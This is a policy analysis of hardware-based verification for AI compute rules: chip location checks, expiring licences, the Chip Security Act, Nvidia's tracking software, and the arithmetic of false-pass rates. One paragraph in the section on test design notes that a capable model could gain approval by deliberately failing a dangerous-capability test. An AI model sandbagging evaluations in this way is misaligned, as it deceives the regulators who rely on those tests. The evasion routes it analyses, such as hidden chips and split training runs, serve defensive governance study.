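| Attestation | Proves | On sale in the H100 | Requires research and development for regulatory use |
| Location by signal delay | Proves | Free software from Nvidia; the H100 has suitable security features | Near-term |
| Training logs with re-runs | Proves | Published protocols | Requires research and development |
| Link limits built into chips | Prevents | Proposals | Speculative |
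| Licences that expire | Prevents | Detailed designs and a commercial precedent | Requires research and development |
| FlexHEG | Both | A design | Requires research and development |
| Visits by inspectors | Proves | Long-standing use in other industries | Currently deployable |

The mechanisms an international treaty would need most are the least developed. Ansari cites an estimate that chip companies would take 18 months to 4 years to develop on-chip controls, and that enough data centres would take another 4 years to install the new chips. If work started in January 2027, the controls would come into wide use sometime between mid-2032 and the start of 2035.

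Most plans for international agreements therefore also rely on people. Of the eight plans that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, seven include on-site inspectors, seven a register of chip locations, four on-chip verification, and three expiring licences. An Oxford report by Harack and colleagues (2025) and a plan by Baker and colleagues (2025) both combine on-chip checks with inspectors, cameras and measuring devices outside the chips. Neither includes a kill switch. The plan by Baker and colleagues has no hardware that prevents anything, while the Oxford report adds link limits and expiring licences.

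### The Chip Security Act and Nvidia's software

The US Congress is close to requiring location checks on exported chips through the Chip Security Act. Members introduced the bill in the House on 15 May 2025, and a House committee approved it 42 to 0 on 26 March 2026 (The Lobby, *Chip Security Act*). By November, the Senate had added it to its version of the annual defence bill (The Korea Times, *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*, 2026).

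On 3 December 2026, Senator Tim Scott gave the last approval the Act needed to go into the final defence bill, according to unnamed sources quoted in Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. The Act was not yet law because Congress still had to pass that bill, though it has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

The Senate's original text would have made the Commerce Department require location verification within 180 days. The Act would also make chipmakers tell the government if they suspect that chips have reached a prohibited user, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. Eastland describes the version bound for the final bill as requiring location tracking *or* inventory monitoring. A signed reply within 10 milliseconds is hard evidence of where a chip is, but an inventory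 that the customer fills in is soft evidence. If the Commerce Department accepted such inventories, the servers in Shanghai could still have been listed as being in Malaysia.

Nvidia already has software, called Fleet Intelligence, that estimates a chip's location from the chip's own data and from network delays. Nvidia announced it in December 2025 and said it had no kill switch, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA's Latest Software Service Tracks GPU Location* (2025). Converge Digest's *NVIDIA's New GPU Fleet Intelligence Platform* (2026) reported that it has been generally available for free since May 2026. Customers install the software themselves. Nvidia doesn't automatically receive every customer's location data, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*.

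On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the US to use the software. Nvidia said that the software covered more than 100,000 data-centre chips and that the company would keep checking customers' sites in person. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, so the software covers roughly 0.5% of them.

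Nvidia hasn't said how it will enforce the requirement or what penalty a company would face for ignoring it, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. It could refuse to sell to that company again, but that threat is weaker against a buyer that already has all the chips it wants.

An industry group that included Nvidia had earlier said chip tracking was untested and might be technically infeasible. Nvidia's announcement weakens the claim that tracking can't work at all. But it doesn't show that the software can withstand an owner who tries to deceive it, and the Act's effect on smuggling depends on that.

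### Why a developer or chipmaker might accept hardware controls

A regulator could approve some requests faster by checking a signed count of operations, which takes seconds, instead of having inspectors go through files, which might take weeks. The safety tests themselves would take as long as before. Quick checks also help a regulator that hasn't committed to inspecting, because it saves little time by skipping them.

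Signed reports could also let developers reveal less. A safe developer stayed silent even though approval was worth 1, because opening its systems carried a 30% chance of losing 5, an expected loss of 1.5. If a signed report revealed only the facts the regulator needed and cut that chance to 2%, the expected loss would fall to 0.1, and the developer would provide the report.

Chipmakers might be able to sell to more countries. In November, the Commerce Department said it would restrict shipments of advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and other Southeast Asian countries that Chinese companies had used to get computing power, according to The Standard. Honest buyers there lose access along with dishonest ones, much as the regulator in the approval example refuses everyone when it can't tell developers apart.

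Suppose the US government gains 1 from a sale to an honest buyer and loses 9 if the buyer diverts the chips, and 15% of buyers would divert them. Its expected payoff from allowing sales is 0.85 − 0.15 × 9 = −0.5, so it blocks them all. Hardware could change that decision in two ways:

- Location checks could deter diversion, because smugglers would expect to lose future supplies. If the share of buyers that divert chips fell to 5%, the government would expect 0.95 − 0.45 = 0.5.
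- Expiring licences could limit the damage. If diverted chips stopped working after a month and the loss fell from 9 to 1, the government would expect 0.85 − 0.15 = 0.7, even if as many buyers diverted chips as before.

### Objections to hardware controls

Critics say the controls would be expensive, and The Standard notes that the Chip Security Act could bring Nvidia new compliance costs. This objection is weak for location checks, because the estimated cost of a server network is low and Nvidia gives its software away. It is much stronger for FlexHEGs, because chip companies would have to redesign their products and nobody knows how much performance customers would lose.

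New security features can also have weaknesses. Researchers have repeatedly broken the protected areas in Intel's processors. A flaw in a location check might let smugglers deceive the government, but an attacker might use a flaw in a remote off-switch to shut down thousands of chips at once. That risk is a good reason to begin with hardware that only produces evidence. Ansari also argues that regulators should aim for devices that reveal tampering, as nuclear inspectors do, since no device can resist every attack. Whether such a device would be reliable enough depends on how often it would miss cheating.

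Customers may not believe that a chip with tracking features does only what its maker says. Chinese officials have warned Nvidia against such features and against possible "backdoors", according to Vietnam Star. Other foreign buyers could also turn to rival suppliers. The chipmaker can't prove that its chips have no hidden functions, which is the same difficulty that a developer with a safe model has. It can publish the design of the security processor, as the open-source projects OpenTitan and Caliptra do, so that outsiders can look for flaws. This helps, but it doesn't prove that the factory built exactly that design and added nothing else. Some customers may accept tracking anyway if it gets them more chips. In Southeast Asia, Nvidia reportedly offered official partner status and preferred access to cloud companies that enrolled in its tracking system.

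The most serious political objection to licences is that they would give a government power over every computer that depends on them. The government could withhold a renewal to win a trade dispute or to punish a company for criticising it. Many countries would refuse to run important services on chips that a foreign government could disable. Petrie and colleagues suggest requiring approval from several governments, either all of them or a majority.

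Suppose five governments share control, and in any year each has a 10% chance of refusing a renewal without good reason, independently of the others. If all five must approve, a lawful user has a 41% chance of being blocked that year. If three approvals are enough, that chance falls below 1%, but three governments could then keep a dangerous project running even if the other two had found a real violation.

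Nobody has built a shared licensing system of this kind. Its designers would have to decide who holds the keys and what a chip should do if a government doesn't answer in time. If the chip stops, any government whose signature is required can shut it down by not answering. If the chip keeps working, a developer that expects a refusal has a reason to delay the government's answer.

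## Checking whether the device is hard enough to rely on

No real device is perfectly hard. Some violators will get past a chip's signed reports, as some liars get past an inspector, so a regulator has to decide how many undetected violators it can accept.

The *false-pass rate*, *e*, is the probability that a violator nevertheless obtains a pass. In the approval example, 60% of developers are safe. Approving one of them gains the regulator 1, and approving an unsafe one costs it *L*. If safe developers always pass and the regulator approves everyone who passes, it expects

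0.6 − 0.4*eL*.

The regulator gets 0 if it refuses everyone, so relying on a pass is worthwhile only if the false-pass rate *e* is at most 1.5/*L*. It can tolerate a rate of 75% when *L* is 2, but only 1.5% when *L* is 100.

The same device can therefore be good enough for one decision and useless for another. With a false-pass rate of 6%, the regulator expects 0.55 when *L* is 2, nearly as much as with perfect proof. When *L* is 100, it expects −1.8 and would do better to refuse everyone. A trial with a few hundred users, which the regulator can stop, might resemble the case where *L* is 2. Publishing a model's weights is closer to the case where *L* is 100, because nobody can take them back.

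The limit also depends on how many developers are unsafe. If 95% of them were safe, the regulator could tolerate a rate of 19/*L*, or 19% when *L* is 100.

### Where false passes come from

Suppose 5% of violators can do their forbidden training on undeclared chips, where the device can't detect it, and the device misses 1% of the rest. The false-pass rate is then 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.01, or about 6%.

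| Improvement | False-pass rate | Largest loss at which a pass is worth relying on |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.0% | 25 |
| Device never misses | 5.0% | 30 |
| Violators with undeclared chips fall to 2.5% | 3.5% | 43 |
| Violators with undeclared chips fall to 0.5% | 1.5% | 100 |

Engineers could spend years perfecting this device and barely change which decisions it can support. Money spent on finding undeclared chips would have a much larger effect.

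Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, give a fuller list of what a verifier has to establish:

1. The developer describes its declared computing truthfully.
2. What it declares obeys the rules.
3. Its known data centres do nothing undeclared.
4. It has no hidden data centres or large scattered collections of chips.

They argue that the scheme is about as strong as its weakest part, because a rational violator will choose the route where it is least likely to be caught. In the 6% example, only a few violators had a choice of route. If all of them could get undeclared chips, and inspectors found such chips 70% of the time, the false-pass rate would be 30% no matter how good the device was.

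### What makes one test better than another

*Probabilistic verification in mechanism design* (Ball and Kattwinkel, 2025) gives a general theory of tests that sometimes pass those who should fail. The developer reports its type, and the regulator then picks a pass–fail test. Each type has its own probability of passing if it tries, but any type can fail on purpose, and the regulator can't tell whether a failure was deliberate.

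This matters for tests of dangerous abilities. If a regulator approves models that fail to design a weapon, a capable model can gain approval by failing deliberately. A useful test must be hard for a violator to pass.

One test is *more discerning* than another for safe developers if the regulator could convert its results into those of the other test without helping anyone else. Take three tests:

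| Test | Safe developers who pass | Unsafe developers who pass | Regulator expects if *L* is 2 | Regulator expects if *L* is 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 6% | 0.55 | −1.8 |
| B | 90% | 20% | 0.38 | −7.5 |
| C | 90% | 1% | 0.53 | 0.14 |

To convert A into B, the regulator counts each pass on A as a pass with probability 0.9 and each failure as a failure. Safe developers then pass 90% of the time, as they would on B, but unsafe ones pass 5.4% of the time, compared with 20% on B. A is therefore more discerning than B. Ball and Kattwinkel prove that the regulator can give safe developers A instead of B and still achieve any outcome it could have achieved with B.

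Neither A nor C is more discerning than the other. Any conversion of C that lets every safe developer pass also lets every unsafe one pass, and no conversion of A cuts the pass rate for unsafe developers to 1% while 90% of safe ones still pass. The choice therefore depends on the stakes, and C is better when *L* is above 3, even though a tenth of safe developers fail it.

Different tests may also catch different violators. A check on training logs exposes a developer that falsified them but not one with a hidden data centre, and a satellite search does the reverse, so neither is the most discerning test. The regulator can run both or, if it can run only one, choose at random so that no violator can count on getting the test it would pass.

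In another of their examples, a type's chance of passing as another falls exponentially with the distance between them. An electricity meter might work similarly. Suppose a developer that exceeds its limit by *d* times the meter's typical error passes with probability e^(−*d*), where e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718. Then 37% of violators pass when *d* is 1, and 0.7% pass when *d* is 5. Small violations get through more often but usually do less harm. If the small violation causes a loss of 2 when it passes and the large one causes a loss of 100, the expected losses are similar, at 0.74 and 0.67.

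Ball and Kattwinkel note that an imperfect test would work almost as well as a perfect one if the regulator could make the penalty for failing as severe as it liked. A violator with a 1% chance of beating the device gains 0.01 on average from trying, so a fine of just over 0.01 for failing is enough to deter it. But a violator with undeclared chips knows it will pass, so no fine for failing deters it. The average pass rate of 6% combines both kinds of violator, so it doesn't show this difference.

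### Chips that nobody has declared

A device reports only on the chips it is attached to. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that as dangerous training requires fewer chips, finding hidden chips will be the first part of enforcement to fail.

Large data centres are hard to hide mainly because of their cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100 chips has cooling towers or large water-cooled systems, which look unusual on a building that size. The equipment at a 1,000-chip site looks like a hospital's or a supermarket's.

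| H100 chips at the site | Time to perform 10²⁶ operations | How easily outsiders could find it |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 29 days | Difficult to conceal, but not impossible |
| 10,000 | 290 days | Mostly detectable unless someone conceals it |
| 1,000 | 8 years | Cooling looks like that of ordinary commercial buildings |
| 100 | 79 years | Fits inside a 12-metre container |

A program that looks for data centres in satellite images found every one above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below that. Small data centres are also hard to identify from electricity records, because millions of ordinary businesses use about 0.1 megawatts too. One estimate puts the number of data centres above 10 megawatts at between 335 and 1,325 worldwide, few enough for inspectors to visit them all, but between 10,000 and 30,000 use more than 0.1 megawatts.

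These findings rest on public research, and intelligence agencies may see more. But Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody could be fully confident that a government wasn't hiding a site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

Sales records limit how many chips could be hidden. The research organisation Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think others could trace much of the rest, which would leave about a million chips unaccounted for. Many of those probably belong to small companies with nothing to hide. But a million chips working together could perform 10²⁶ operations in three days, so even a small fraction of them would matter.

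If officials tracked every new chip from the factory, they would need to search for hidden chips only once, when the rules began. Without tracking, the hidden stock could keep growing.

A developer can also hide a training run by splitting it between cloud companies. Ansari cites a calculation that the training of BLOOM, a language model released in 2022, could in theory have been disguised as 58 jobs of 10²² operations each. Even if each cloud company reported its own job truthfully, the regulator would see the whole run only if it combined the reports.

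### Who made the device and who holds its keys

A signed report from a chip is only as trustworthy as whoever controls the signing keys. If the manufacturer kept copies of the keys, it could sign a false report that would pass any signature check, and its assurance that it wouldn't do so is soft evidence.

How much this matters depends on who relies on the report. A US regulator checking a US developer may be content to trust Nvidia, although Nvidia earns its money from developers. Chinese officials checking the same developer would have to trust an American company that answers to the American government. American officials would have the same problem when checking a developer that uses Huawei chips.

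Ansari considers state interference in the supply chain a more serious threat than attacks on individual chips. Even a government with specialist laboratories would struggle to alter thousands of finished chips one at a time, but a hidden flaw in the design could affect every chip in a production run.

The false-pass rate depends on whether chips are compromised independently or through a shared design. Suppose each chip has a 1% chance of being compromised, independently of the others. A violator that needs 10,000 compromised chips for a forbidden run would have almost no chance of getting them by luck. If instead the design has a 1% chance of being compromised, there is a 1% chance that all 10,000 chips are compromised.

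Baker and colleagues suggest that rivals agree on one simple, open design for the monitoring equipment, watch each other's factories, and take apart a random sample of the finished devices. This is more practical for a small separate monitor than for an AI chip, which is far more complex and contains valuable commercial secrets. The parties could also let a verifier they choose, rather than the manufacturer, approve a chip's software. This protects the verifier from the manufacturer but makes the chip's owner depend on the verifier.

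### Owners who tamper with their own chips

Security features normally protect a customer from outsiders. When a regulator relies on them, the customer itself may want to defeat them, and it has the chip in its own building. Ansari points out that the H100's protections were designed for customers sharing a cloud service and don't protect the chip from physical attack.

The record of secure hardware is mixed. According to Baker and colleagues, lone researchers with small budgets have sometimes defeated leading companies' security features. Intel reported that in 2024 people found 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's equipment for protected computing and for proving a chip's identity. Other products have improved. For example, breaking into an up-to-date iPhone is much harder than it was ten years ago.

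Software updates can repair some faults but not those built into the chip. Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Chipmakers also have commercial reasons to prioritize speed and early release over security.

Devices that reveal tampering without preventing it may be adequate if inspectors examine enough of them. Suppose a developer has altered 1,000 of its 10,000 devices, and inspectors examine 30 at random. They have a 96% chance of picking at least one altered device. If they recognise an altered device only half the time, their chance of finding the tampering falls to 79%, and they would have to examine about 60 devices to raise it to 95%.

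### When the device measures the wrong thing

A count of operations doesn't measure danger, so a dangerous model that stays below the regulator's limit passes without any cheating. Suppose 10% of dangerous models stay below the limit and the rest pass at the same 6% rate. Then about 15% of dangerous models pass, and better hardware can't bring that below 10%.

Experts don't agree on where the limit should be. Koopmanschap and Barten compare four plans from 2025 that would ban training above a certain size. One sets the limit at 10²⁴ operations, another at 10²⁵ and the other two at 10²⁷, so the highest is a thousand times the lowest.

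Any fixed limit on computing weakens over time, as better algorithms let developers get the same abilities from less computing. Suppose the amount needed falls by two thirds each year. After three years, a model that once took 10²⁶ operations would take 3.7 × 10²⁴, and a site with 1,000 chips could train it in 107 days instead of eight years. The regulator could lower the limit to match, but it would then have to find much smaller sites and monitor many more harmless users.

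**Computing spent after training** also weakens the link in other ways. Ansari wrote in April 2026 that adapting an existing model by further training typically takes less than 1% of the computing used for the original. A group that downloaded a model trained with 10²⁶ operations could therefore adapt it with fewer than 10²⁴, or about a month on 1,000 chips. A meter on the group's chips would record only the adaptation, not the original training. One of the four plans from 2025 separately bans further training above 10²³ operations, but even that limit would allow a good deal of adaptation.

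A developer could also train a large model, never release it, and use its answers to train a smaller one that stays below the limit. The smaller model's training record would be accurate, but the regulator would miss the problem unless it also knew about the larger model.

Finally, users can get more from a model by letting it work longer or try more often. A model that completes a dangerous task in 5% of attempts has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in 50 independent attempts, which is enough if the user can recognise a success. The training log is the same whether the user runs the model once or 50 times. Ansari found no comprehensive plan for regulating this kind of computing.

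A count of operations is still useful evidence that a developer hasn't trained an exceptionally large model. A regulator can also use it to decide which models to test first.

### Several checks at once

A regulator can combine checks so that a violator has to beat all of them. Baker and colleagues describe six layers:

- security features inside the AI chips
- devices that read the data passing between chips
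- sensors that measure such things as power use
- protection and rewards for whistleblowers
- interviews with staff
- intelligence gathering by governments

Suppose three checks each miss 20% of violators. If they fail independently, all three miss a violator with probability 0.2³, or 0.8%. Multiplying the miss rates this way is wrong if the same thing can defeat all the checks.

For example, suppose that 5% of violators have hidden chips that none of the three checks can detect. If each check still misses 20% of violators overall, it must miss about 16% of the others. All three then miss a violator with probability 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.16³, or about 5.4%, which is nearly seven times the 0.8% expected if the checks missed violators independently.

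Checks can share other weaknesses. Two devices may come from one factory or rely on the same computers to analyse their readings, and a government that intimidates whistleblowers can also coach the staff whom inspectors interview. Baker and colleagues call their six layers "largely independent", but nobody has yet built and tested all six together. Combining checks can also create new faults. Harack, Trager and colleagues warn in *Verification for International AI Governance* that complicated combinations of cryptographic systems can do this.

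The best check to add is usually one that fails for a different reason from the existing ones. A whistleblower can reveal a hidden data centre that no chip would report. If 50 people work there and each has an independent 2% chance of speaking up in a year, the chance that at least one does is 64%. With ten people, it is only 18%. A government running a secret project would also choose people who are unlikely to talk. Each extra check also adds another chance of accusing a safe developer.

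An extra check helps only if it covers the route violators would take. If they would use hidden chips, adding a fourth check on the training logs does not help.

### Whether present hardware could support a treaty

Harack and colleagues are among the more hopeful researchers. They judge that nobody could verify rules on data-centre computing today, but that countries could after five years of serious effort. For this judgement, they assume that algorithms improve quickly, developers can spread training across many small sites, and armies and spies use AI for secret work.

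Harack and colleagues propose a design with two data centres whose hardware both sides have inspected. The first, in the developer's country, runs the developer's computations and publishes cryptographic fingerprints of the records, which prevent the records from being changed unnoticed but don't reveal their contents. The developer later sends the records to the second centre, which is on neutral ground. That centre checks them against the fingerprints, runs the verifier's tests and erases the data. Harack and colleagues think existing hardware could do something close to this, and point out that cryptography already lets strangers verify one another on the internet.

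The designers acknowledge that their design isn't sufficient by itself for AI systems that use outside tools such as the internet, since data can enter and leave through those tools. This gap is important because many AI agents use such tools.

Baker and colleagues are more doubtful about the chips themselves, and expect the security features of current and next-generation AI chips to be unreliable. Their working paper draws on 18 expert interviews and had not been through formal peer review. They say violators will probably be able to get round both the chip-based checks and the separate devices until researchers solve a long list of problems. They allow that existing chips might turn out to be secure enough, and report that the UK's AI Security Institute has used protected computing in a trial of confidential safety tests with Anthropic. That trial shows that the method can work between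 willing partners, but not how well it would resist a government trying to cheat.

Simpler methods may be enough for known data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten consider inspectors, cameras and measuring devices technically sufficient there, because someone can cut the power if doubts remain. They are much less confident about undiscovered sites. Ansari cites Mueller's more sceptical argument that AI computing is "just distributed computing", so governing it would require control over computers everywhere. Ansari adds that large training runs could become hard to detect within a decade if distributed training keeps improving.

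These writers disagree mainly about how soon engineers could have the strongest hardware checks ready, and whether anyone could find hidden chips before then.

A government also has to consider what happens if it refuses to sign. In the approval example, the regulator loses nothing by refusing, but without a treaty two rivals might race to build dangerous systems. If refusing leads to a loss of *c*, relying on a pass is worthwhile when *e* is at most (0.6 + *c*)/(0.4*L*). With *L* at 100, a false-pass rate of 6% is too high when *c* is 0 but acceptable once *c* reaches about 1.8. A government that fears an uncontrolled race will therefore accept weaker evidence than one that doesn't, even if their engineers agree about the hardware.
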